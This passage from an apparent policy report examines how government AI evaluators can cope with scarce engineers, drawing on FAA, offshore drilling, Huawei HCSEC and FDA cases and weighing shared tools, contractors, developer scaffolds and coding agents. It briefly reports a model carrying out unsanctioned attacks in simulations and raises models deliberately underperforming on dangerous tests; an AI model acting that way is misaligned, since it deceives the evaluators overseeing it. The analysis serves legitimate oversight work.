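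Boeing's delegated employees were also reviewing their own employer's product, a problem that more FAA engineers could not have fully solved. The inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough.

Congressional investigators put more weight on influence than on staffing. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests, held after the crashes, of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also thought senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review. Representatives DeFazio and Larsen wrote to the inspector general about a different fault. A warning that two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft, and Boeing concealed this for over a year. The two representatives accused the FAA of refusing to act on it. If they were right, the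 FAA had all the facts it needed by then but was unwilling to use them.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that changed the certification process and strengthened staffing in the division that oversees Boeing. Two months later, the inspector general made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing these issues were "not effective". That audit covered production, while the MCAS failure was in how the FAA approved a design, so it doesn't prove that the certification reforms failed. It is still a disappointing result, because it concerned the same regulator and the same company almost four years after the law passed.

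### Offshore drilling and a 25% pay rise

On 20 April 2010, an oil well under the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers. The resulting spill was one of the worst environmental disasters in US history. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had engineers who reviewed companies' drilling plans and inspectors who visited the rigs. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the agency lacked the resources, training and petroleum engineering experience to oversee deepwater drilling safely. The agency also collected the government's revenue from the industry, which gave it a reason to keep production going.

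Better engineers might have questioned BP's plans for the well, but the federal rules also had gaps. Before the blowout, the crew misread a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking. The rules did not require that test or explain how to do it, so an extra engineer who only checked the plans against the rules would have had no requirement about it to enforce.

The government split up the agency, and in 2011 a new body, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), took over safety and inherited the recruitment problem. In 2014 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed field offices in the three Interior Department bureaus that oversee oil and gas. Officials in most of the offices said they still had difficulty filling vacancies, particularly for petroleum engineers and geologists. They blamed lower pay than in industry and slow hiring. Many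 also worried about losing staff to oil companies.

In 2012, after Congress allowed the bureaus to pay more, BSEE announced a 25% increase in base salary for petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in most of its Gulf of Mexico locations. The increase covered current staff as well as new recruits, according to BSEE's *Ocean Energy Safety Advisory Committee (OESC)*. Raising pay for existing staff is expensive, but limiting the raise to new recruits would give experienced staff a good reason to leave.

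For example, if a government engineer earned $100,000 and an oil company offered $150,000, the company would pay 50% more. A 25% raise would bring the government salary to $125,000 and cut the gap to 20%. Some people would accept that gap for shorter hours or a more secure job, though others would still leave.

In 2016, four years after Interior introduced special pay rates and other incentives, GAO found that the department had not evaluated whether they worked. By then the oil industry was in a severe downturn, so companies were hiring fewer engineers and government jobs had become more attractive. *GAO faults feds on key response to BP spill*, an article carried by the offshore industry association NOIA, describes the auditors' concern about what would happen when the industry recovered.

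Interior could have learned more by comparing vacancies in similar posts with and without the special rates, before and after the change. The raise probably helped if vacancies fell much further in the better-paid group, but the downturn was probably responsible if they fell equally in both. A government that raises pay for scarce specialists needs to collect these figures from the start, because it can't reconstruct rejected job offers years later.

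### The centre that Huawei paid for

In 2005, the British telecoms company BT signed a contract with Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, for equipment in its national network. British officials worried that the Chinese state could use weaknesses in the equipment to spy on the network or disrupt it. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei set up and paid for a laboratory in Banbury, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where British staff with security clearance looked for flaws in Huawei's products. It opened in November 2010.

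HCSEC is the closest of the five cases to AI testing. Its staff worked with a company's secrets and examined complicated software that kept changing, and it had to compete with private employers to hire them.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was sceptical of the centre in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The centre had 22 staff in January 2013 and was working at reduced capacity. It also needed both the product code and the underlying platform code, but Huawei only began to release both in March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. Extra staff could not have tested that code sooner. The committee objected most to a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, employ the staff.

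The UK government disagreed. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by its National Security Adviser, argued that Huawei employees had better access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for outsiders. The review instead proposed an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, GCHQ control over senior appointments, and a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

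#### Recruitment

Annual reports on the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) show that it hired nine people and lost five between 2013 and 2014, which took it from 21 staff to 25 with four posts still vacant. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed a national shortage of cyber security skills and the requirement for Developed Vetting in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). Some recruits resigned when they saw the security questionnaire.

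Between April and December 2015, the centre received 359 applications. It interviewed 115 people by telephone and 29 in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one withdrew before starting, which left eight new staff, or about one for every 45 applications, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). Vetting then typically took another six months, during which new staff worked under escort. In 2017, three recruits failed vetting after starting work.

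Output grew much faster than the number of staff:

| Year | Staff near the end of the year | Product evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 |
| 2017 | Not published | 27 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 |

From 2014 to 2018, the staff grew by about half and the number of product evaluations rose almost eightfold. Some of the increase in evaluations may come from a change in what counted as one product, since an early evaluation could cover several types of equipment. The pandemic largely caused the fall in 2020 by limiting how many people could work in the secure building.

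Better tools and a different division of labour probably explain much of the rest. The centre's researchers wrote programs that searched Huawei's code for likely flaws and for repeats of known ones. From 2015, the centre planned to separate routine product tests, which relied on automated tools, from deeper research. It could then recruit ordinary software testers for the routine tests, who were much easier to find than expert security researchers. Even so, according to the 2016 report, the centre relied on "a few very talented people" to advance its research.

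#### A problem that more staff could not fix

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and other programs turn it into the binary that runs on a machine. HCSEC examined source code, so its findings applied to British networks only if that code had produced the binaries running there. The usual check is to rebuild the product from the source and compare the result with the installed version.

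Huawei's products often failed this check. Its engineers used outdated tools, some tools that could give a different result each time, and build machines with leftovers from earlier work. By July 2018, only one of four trial products could be built repeatably, and no operator had yet installed that version, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). The board had earlier advised that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, but now gave only "limited assurance".

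In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* attributed the remaining risks to serious defects in Huawei's engineering and ruled out the centre's staffing as a cause. The board had some interest in that conclusion because it was responsible for the centre's competence. But the technical explanation is convincing, because a larger team would have run into the same unrepeatable builds.

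The centre's engineers did matter to the discovery, because they had to work out the problem's causes from an extremely complicated build process. The board thought this took exceptional skill. A weaker team might have kept examining source code and reporting its results with too much confidence.

Huawei's funding does not seem to have softened the centre's criticism. The centre's findings helped justify some of the harshest official statements any government had made about the company's software. The yearly audits also found and corrected some ways Huawei might have influenced the centre. In the first year, for example, Huawei's British management had set the centre's staff bonuses without consulting its managers. But GCHQ led the oversight and could say no to Huawei, so this case is poor evidence that company-funded testing would work without a strong government chair.

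The centre also could not make Huawei improve. Huawei presented a plan to spend $2 billion on its engineering over five years, but the board considered the plan too vague. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed many specific faults and produced eight repeatable builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The government had already decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. Its immediate reason was new American sanctions, which made it harder for the centre to vouch for future products.

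### Company fees at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may be the best example of a regulator that overcame a shortage of technical staff. The FDA must review a new drug's trials and approve the drug before a company can sell it in the United States. By the early 1990s, reviews often took more than two years. The agency said it had too few doctors, chemists and statisticians to go faster, and drug companies and patients' groups wanted quicker decisions.

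Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged drug companies yearly fees and a fee for each application so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. The law also required a minimum level of public funding, so that Congress could not replace its own funding with the companies' fees.

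The FDA hired several hundred more people, and reviews became much faster. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Staffing was a plausible limit because most of the other requirements were already in place. Companies wanted a decision, the law required them to submit evidence, and reviewers had established ways to judge it.

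But the fees came with deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. A manager with a deadline may find faster ways to work even without new staff. Pressure from AIDS activists had also begun to speed up some reviews before 1992, and companies may have learned to submit better applications.

The main criticism is that fees buy influence. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so it can't directly buy a favourable decision. Influence by the industry as a whole is more plausible. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies beforehand. If the programme lapsed, the agency would lose the money for many of its reviewers, so its leaders have a reason to care whether the industry is satisfied with the service.

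Deadlines may also affect safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers under pressure may have approved some drugs they had doubts about. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications both take longer to review and carry more risk. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. If the deadlines did cause the harm, the fault would be in how Congress designed the targets, which measured speed and not the quality of decisions.

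The fees also distorted the agency's priorities. GAO found that the FDA had cut staff and resources for activities the fees did not cover, partly to meet the law's minimum spending on drug reviews. For years, the law prevented the agency from using most of the fees to monitor drugs after approval. A regulator funded this way can therefore fix its staff shortage in the work companies want done quickly while making it worse elsewhere.

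### Which features carry over to AI testing

The FAA still needed engineers who understood Boeing's software after it had handed most of the checking to Boeing, and a government that relies on AI developers' own test results has the same need. An experienced evaluation engineer is more likely to notice that a developer used a small token budget or left out failed runs. But the engineer also needs access to the logs, as the FAA needed the documents on MCAS.

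AI evaluators face a problem similar to HCSEC's with source code and binaries. An evaluator may test an early version of a model before release, and the developer may then train it further or change its safeguards. The results apply to the public version only if the changes were small or the evaluator tests it again. More engineers could repeat the tests faster, but they would still depend on the developer to disclose the changes.

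HCSEC's growth in output suggests that a few excellent researchers who build good tools can make many less specialised colleagues productive. AI evaluators could do something similar by sharing a test harness across many subjects and using coding agents for routine work. Their tools may need more upkeep than HCSEC's did, though, because new models can make a test too easy within months.

The largest difference between these cases and frontier AI is the speed of change. Toyota's throttle system stayed the same while NASA studied it for ten months. HCSEC aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. A frontier model may have several successors in that time. A government that borrows specialists for one long investigation could therefore get excellent findings on a model that few people still use. Borrowing works better for questions whose answers change more slowly,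 such as whether a sandbox design is secure or a scoring method is sound.

Staff numbers matter less for AI evaluation than they did at the FDA because AI evaluation lacks settled standards. New drug reviewers joined an agency with decades of practice in judging clinical trials, while AI evaluators still disagree about how much elicitation is enough, which scaffold to use, and what score should cause alarm. If a government doubled its engineers without settling such questions, it might get twice as many results that nobody could compare. Some of the new staff would have to develop methods, which is harder to speed up by hiring. Deepwater Horizon shows the danger of having people to check plans but no adequate rule to check them against.

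Drug companies paid the FDA for faster reviews because they could not sell a drug without one. AI developers would gain little from paying UK AISI or the EU AI Office to work faster, because UK AISI has no power to block a release and the AI Act does not require the Office to approve a model before it goes on sale. A government could make fees compulsory, but if it promised quick decisions in return, it would risk the same pressure on quality that critics found at the FDA.

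The offshore regulator's 25 per cent raise is only a rough guide to AI pay. A raise that size can close much of a moderate gap with industry, but the gap between state evaluators and the leading AI developers is far wider for the most sought-after people. Such a raise might do more for platform and security engineers.

Finally, failures in other sectors are easier to see. Crashes, spills and drug withdrawals let auditors check regulators' earlier decisions. A government that underestimates an AI model may never find out, either because nobody misuses the ability it missed or because investigators can't trace an attack to the model. State evaluators therefore can't rely on accidents to reveal a shortage of engineers.

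## What can replace a large in-house engineering team?

A government evaluator that can't hire enough engineers can try to reduce the number it needs by adopting software others have written, paying outside firms, using material from the developers it tests, sharing tests with other governments, or giving work to AI coding agents. Its own staff still have to judge whether the results are any good.

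### Shared open-source tools

Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI models, dropped its own evaluation framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now writes all its new tests in Inspect. According to AISI, Apollo switched because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internal workings.

A new institute probably saves even more, because it would otherwise have to build a framework before testing anything. Inspect Evals adds more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI has also released free tools such as Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long log, and optstop, which saves computing time by ending parts of a test once the results are precise enough.

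An evaluator that uses Inspect still needs a platform to run tests on. METR built its own cloud system on top of Inspect and has made that system public. AISI's Playbook now gives newcomers a design to copy, though someone still has to install the software, connect it to local computers and adapt it to local security rules. The ready-made tests are public, so an evaluator that wants private tests of dangerous abilities has to write them itself.

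When institutes share software, a fault in it can also affect all their results. While Inspect was ignoring the reasoning setting for some models, two institutes could have tested one of those models separately, got the same low score, and taken the agreement as confirmation. Singapore's institute has its own framework, Moonshot, so repeating a test in both would expose some such faults, but would take some of the labour that sharing had saved.

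Other institutes also depend on Britain to keep paying for Inspect. The code is open source, so they could carry on without AISI, but Inspect has had a new release every two or three days. Keeping up even part of that work would probably take several full-time engineers.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

AISI already pays an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, to maintain the Inspect Evals collection, according to a forum comment by Jay, who heads technology and standards for the collection at Arcadia. Arcadia's developers are remote contractors, and Jay was in Australia at the time, so AISI gets work from people who would not move to London or join the civil service. But Jay also said that a restructuring at Arcadia had made its future hiring uncertain, and AISI has little control over such changes.

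An evaluator can also buy finished work. In November 2024, AISI offered bounties for new tests and scaffolds. The European Commission has invited bids to provide the EU AI Office with technical help on AI safety, and part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. This could suit the Office well, since a contractor may be able to hire people the Commission can't.

The buyer still has to specify the test and check what the contractor delivers. If every model fails on a new cyber range, the defences may be strong, or one machine may be broken. To tell which, an official must be able to attack the range or read the logs of an agent that tried. Such faults are easy to miss, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed.

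Private auditors are a newer possibility. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitment implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law that is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

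Auditors could take over some checks that state evaluators want, such as whether a company followed its own safety procedures. Such audits are a weaker substitute for testing the model, because an auditor can confirm that a developer ran a promised test without finding out whether a better scaffold would have changed the score. The developer also pays the auditor, and in Huawei's case that arrangement relied on strong government oversight.

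Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British market for AI testing. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. Another risk is that new testing firms would compete with AISI for the same engineers.

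New firms would also get the least help with the hardest work. The International Network (NAAIMES) wrote a best-practice guide for outside evaluators, but the guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out how to build a test, how to attack a model's safeguards and most of the issues specific to testing agents.

### Scaffolds and results from the developers

The developer usually knows its model best and has already tested it. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company gives AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and exchanges technical information with it. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* (December 2025) adds shared data and joint publications. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes work on evaluating dangerous capabilities.

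A scaffold from the developer could save the evaluator most of its tuning work, which is about a fifth to a quarter of the earlier estimate for testing one model on existing challenges. But the developer has a stake in the score. High scores on useful work help it sell the model, but it may have to add safeguards or delay the release if the model scores high on a dangerous task.

Using a developer's scaffold is less risky than relying on its results, as long as the evaluator also maintains its own scaffold and reports the higher score. If a model scores 45% with the evaluator's scaffold and 52% with the developer's, the evaluator learns that the model can do more than it thought. If the developer's scaffold gets only 38%, the evaluator still reports 45%. Private tasks also make it hard for the developer to build answers into its scaffold. But if the evaluator stops maintaining its own scaffold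 to save labour, a poor one from the developer can lower the reported score.

Results are harder to accept because the evaluator would have to repeat the tests to check them. It could repeat a random sample. If a developer supplies 20 results and one is misleading, repeating three gives a 15% chance of finding it. If five are misleading, the chance of finding at least one rises to 60%. Sampling can therefore uncover a habit of poor testing but will usually miss a single bad result, which could be serious if it concerned biological weapons. The evaluator should repeat tests on the most dangerous subjects first, which requires people who know where a test is likely to go wrong.

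Comparing early results with the developer's own scores, as NAAIMES suggests, is a good way to find a broken set-up. But an evaluator that stops looking for faults once the scores match will copy any mistake the developer made.

Depending on the industry for access can also influence evaluators more slowly. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that independent evaluators need freedom to judge and publish without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers, the ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. They cite earlier research on how people who depend on the industry's computers and models may avoid findings that could cost them access, even if nobody censors them. AISI is exposed to this pressure because it has no legal right to test a model. It has still published findings that its partners can't have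 welcomed, including that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

### Pooling work between governments

If ten institutes each connect the same model, tune a scaffold and read the logs, they repeat much the same work that one institute could, in principle, do for all of them. The International Network has published reports on three joint testing exercises, and Adan and colleagues checked them to see which institute did what.

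In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third, which tested agents. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so national income doesn't explain which institutes ran models. The documents don't show whether Canada's or Kenya's institute wanted a larger role.

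Pooling gave the exercise on agents fluent speakers of more languages than Singapore could easily have covered itself. Besides the hacking tests, the exercise had a part led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah and colleagues describe 158 tasks, ten of them written by Kenya with its own simulated tools. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, Singapore ran them on Moonshot, and people in the participating institutes marked the agents' behaviour and analysed the results. According to Adan and colleagues, the language models used as automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human marking was valuable in those languages.

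Pooling saved much less engineering. Singapore still had to build and run the tests, and the report lists about 70 contributors across both parts of the exercise. A participant that translated and marked tasks learned about its language but not necessarily how to test the next model. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. That would spread skills but repeat some of the engineering that pooling is supposed to avoid.

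Joint exercises have also been too rare to keep up with new models. Adan and colleagues found none published after the one from July 2025. Smaller groups can work faster, as AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Kimi K3 together.

Britain's April 2024 agreement with the United States explicitly included joint tests and shared access to models, but its newer agreements with other countries promise less than joint testing. Its May 2026 agreement with Australia covers shared information, research and testing practice. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also raises the possibility of staff exchanges. These could move scarce skills quickly, but mostly from Britain to Australia at first, because Australia's institute is still being set up, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety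 and security* (2026). The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* contains similar promises about best practice, research priorities and exchanges of expertise. France and Germany announced their own partnership in July, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

Governments have reasons to withhold the most useful material. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking. National interests also limit cooperation. In February 2026, NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and that autumn the White House briefly cut AISI off from new American models.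 An institute that had relied on AISI to test those models would have lost that testing too.

France's institute suggests a way to save labour without a partner. It advises evaluators with few resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It then recommends testing in tiers, much as AISI once planned.

### AI coding agents

AISI has tried AI agents on its own engineering. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using several models to look for security mistakes in a copy of its research platform. They used three methods:

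- a coding agent read the source code and listed possible flaws;
- an agent with an ordinary researcher's access tried to reach data it shouldn't see;
- a security researcher directed an agent and approved each action.

The agents found real flaws, including one that let a user access other people's data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

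Reading the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most work to finish. It produced the most flaws reported as serious, but many were harmless, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere, and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort them. AISI doesn't say how many people were involved, but five people on £100,000 a year would have cost about £19,000 over the two weeks, about 19 times the cost of the tokens. The agents did work that AISI might not otherwise have done, but they also made more work for the engineers who are hardest to replace.

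Researchers have also automated scaffold tuning. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a shift from adjusting prompts by hand to automatic loops. In *Self-Harness* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let a model improve the scaffold it runs in. The model first tries a set of tasks with a very basic scaffold. The system groups the failures by cause, and the model proposes several small changes to the scaffold. The system tests each change on two sets of tasks and keeps it if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

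Three open-weight models improved on all three benchmarks. On command-line tasks whose logs the model had not seen, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Many of the changes were mundane, such as creating the required output file earlier or not repeating a command that keeps failing. Similar faults explained much of the gap between scaffolds in the study by Li and colleagues, so a loop like this could remove a lot of routine tuning.

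The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The system used the unseen tasks to decide which changes to keep, so part of the rise in their scores comes from that selection. Starting from a very basic scaffold also left room for easy gains. An evaluator would need a third set of tasks to get an unbiased final score, and tasks are scarce. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's items for tuning and the rest for the reported result. With the thirty hacking challenges in the earlier example, that leaves six to nine. At a 50% success rate, the standard error on eight independent challenges is about 18 percentage points. Automatic tuning can therefore increase the need for new challenges, which people still have to design and check.

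A model that tunes its own scaffold could also propose useless changes if it were deliberately doing badly on dangerous tasks, so an evaluator should use a different model for the tuning. To keep the tasks private, the evaluator would then have to host an open-weight model, which would be some months behind the best models.

### What happened to programmers' output

Two studies of ordinary software work show how much more work gets finished when AI speeds up coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. After ten months, output measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code) was 2.09 times its earlier level. The paper estimates that the developers' use of AI raised pull requests by about 46%, though some other methods gave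 smaller figures.

Reviewers took on much of the extra work, and each had to handle about twice as many changes. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Only 21% of changes received a written comment from a person, down from 39%. Yet the company didn't have to undo or repair changes more often than before.

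That last result is less reassuring for an evaluator, because a plausible test score that is too low doesn't draw complaints the way faults in ordinary software do. An evaluator that let human review shrink in the same way might not notice the harm.

Other evidence suggests that the decline in review is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half for all kinds of change. AI review doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), it didn't appear to remove developers' difficulty with the volume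 of changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers. Those who adopted every generation of AI coding tool recorded 180% more saved changes to code, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs count equally and start at 1, output at one stage is

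*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what the AI tools produce and *H* is human effort. Doubling *A* raises *Y* by 21%. Even an unlimited *A* raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release the work. In an evaluator, *A* might be the number of new hacking challenges that agents write, and *H* the time of the engineer who confirms that each one works.

Both studies cover AI tools from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer models can probably do more of the checking as well as the writing, which would loosen the limit. At the company in the first study, the gain from AI was 44% in projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older code, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Inspect became public in 2024, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for evaluators.

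### Does AI help evaluators catch up with developers?

State evaluators can afford the same coding tools. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per software developer on Claude Code. For 100 technical staff, that comes to about $1 million a year, or a little over 1% of AISI's budget. AI developers have other advantages, including more computing power and access to their own models before release.

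An evaluator only needs to test the models a developer releases, not match the developer's output. The earlier estimate was 16 to 30 engineer-weeks for four new models. If AI halved the work per model, those four would take 8 to 15 engineer-weeks. But if AI also helped developers release eight models in the same period, the total would return to 16 to 30. Stronger models would add more work because they need harder tests.

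AI help therefore narrows the gap only if it speeds up testing more than it adds to the amount of testing needed. Nobody has measured whether it does for a state evaluator. A net gain seems likely for repairs and for connecting new models, where a program can quickly check whether the work succeeded. It seems less likely for judging whether a sandbox is safe or an agent cheated, which takes experienced people's time. Coding agents probably make evaluators fall behind more slowly, without putting them ahead.

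### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, proposes moving much of the US government's AI evaluation work outside the civil service. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* calls for a federally funded research and development centre, which the government pays for and an outside organisation runs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one example. Such a centre can recruit outside the federal hiring rules. FAS notes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most federal salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

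FAS says a prototype laboratory with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the size of the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, roughly half the $350,000 that IFP assumes for CAISI. At IFP's rate, $130 million would pay for about 370 people.

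Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. If the Commerce Department announced one in January 2027, it would open in mid-2028, several generations of models later. It would also need steady funding from Congress, which currently gives CAISI much less than even the prototype would cost.

The laboratory could not replace CAISI either, because federal rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work objectively, and FAS expects CAISI to supply that expertise. The FAA's trouble supervising Boeing shows why the rule is sensible.

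### How many people are needed to judge the work?

There is no published minimum team size, but the earlier estimates can be used to calculate a rough one. Suppose an evaluator uses shared tools, contractors and coding agents for everything except confirming that the tests work and reading the logs. Those two tasks take about 1.5 to 3 engineer-weeks per subject for each new model. With four new models a month and three subjects (hacking, biology and safeguards), the evaluator needs five to nine engineers for these tasks alone.

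| Work that stays in-house | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Confirm that tests work and read logs, in three subjects | 5–9 |
| Trace faults in the harness | 2 |
| Check sandboxes and security | 2 |
| Specify and inspect work by contractors and developers | 1–2 |
| Total | 10–15 |

The total doesn't include subject experts, managers or anyone who invents new methods. It is also only enough if the substitutes work well. A badly run contract or many false alarms from coding agents would quickly use up the spare time of a group this small.

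At IFP's rate, 10 to 15 engineers would cost $3.5 million to $5.3 million a year, a third to a half of CAISI's budget. They would have to be unusually good, because they would be looking for mistakes in work that other specialists thought was finished. They would also need to keep building some tests themselves, since an engineer who only reviews other people's sandboxes will gradually lose the skill to find their flaws.

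## Is engineering the limit that binds first?

A core team of 10 to 15 engineers can do little without models to test, money for computing and enough time before each release. Legal power and political standing also matter because they affect who gets a model and whether anyone acts on the results. Engineering is the main problem only if the evaluator runs short of engineers before it runs short of any of these.

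### A simple bottleneck model

Count one model tested on one subject, such as hacking, as one evaluation. The number of sound evaluations that an evaluator can finish in a given period is roughly

*N* = min(*A*, *E*/*e*, *C*/*c*)

where *A* is the number that its access to models allows, *E* is the engineer-weeks available, *e* is the engineer-weeks each evaluation takes, *C* is the computing budget and *c* is the computing cost of each evaluation. The smallest of the three terms sets the total, and raising either of the others changes nothing.

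Legal power works mainly through *A*, and money mainly through *E* and *C*. A release date reduces *E* because only the weeks before it count. Political standing can affect *A*, but the formula leaves out its other effects. For example, an evaluation counts towards *N* even if ministers ignore it.

The example below covers one quarter for two imaginary bodies. Its 6 engineer-weeks per evaluation is the middle of the earlier estimate for existing hacking challenges, and the other numbers are invented.

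| | Well-staffed body without guaranteed access | Body with legal powers but few engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers available for testing | 30 | 6 |
| Engineer-weeks (10 per engineer) | 300 | 60 |
| Evaluations that engineering allows, at 6 engineer-weeks each | 50 | 10 |
| Models it can get | 10 | 12 |
| Evaluations that access allows, at 3 subjects per model | 30 | 36 |
| Computing budget | $2 million | $600,000 |
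| Evaluations that computing allows, at $20,000 each | 100 | 30 |
| **Sound evaluations** | **30** | **10** |

The well-staffed body would still complete 30 evaluations with ten more engineers, but only 18 with four fewer models. The body with legal powers would complete 26 evaluations instead of 10 with ten more engineers, and would still complete 10 with four fewer models.

Even an evaluator that receives too few models to keep its engineers busy over a quarter can have too few engineers just before a cluster of releases. Suppose developers offer the well-staffed body four models at once, two weeks before release. Testing all four on three subjects takes 72 engineer-weeks, but 30 engineers can supply only 60 in that time, so the body has to drop two of the twelve evaluations. With ten more engineers, it could finish them all.

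The formula also assumes that an evaluator with too few engineers does fewer evaluations, when it might do the same number less carefully. If the body with six engineers spent three engineer-weeks on each evaluation, it could publish 20 reports, and outsiders would struggle to tell which were sound.

Engineers can sometimes make up for poor access, too. An evaluator with only the public version of a model may still be able to measure its hidden abilities by getting around the safeguards.

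### Signs of a shortage

An evaluator limited by engineering would leave some of its access to models unused. It might turn down models that developers offered, publish results long after a release, or test only one subject when it had planned three.

The public record has a few examples of each, though most could have other explanations. The clearest is UK AISI's nine-week pause in its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. AISI already had access to powerful models but had to rebuild its controls before testing them again.

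Some results also came late. In late September, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations, but it didn't publish the model's Zero Energy results until 1 December. More engineers might have finished the cyber range sooner. But the pause also fell in that period, and AISI may have waited to include GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's published estimates for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cover only hacking. It may also have tested them on biology and kept the results secret, which would be sensible if the results were alarming.

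Outsiders rarely learn what access a developer offered, so they can't count the offers an evaluator turned down. A lack of access is much easier to see because developers announce releases and journalists ask who tested the model.

### UK AISI and the September dispute

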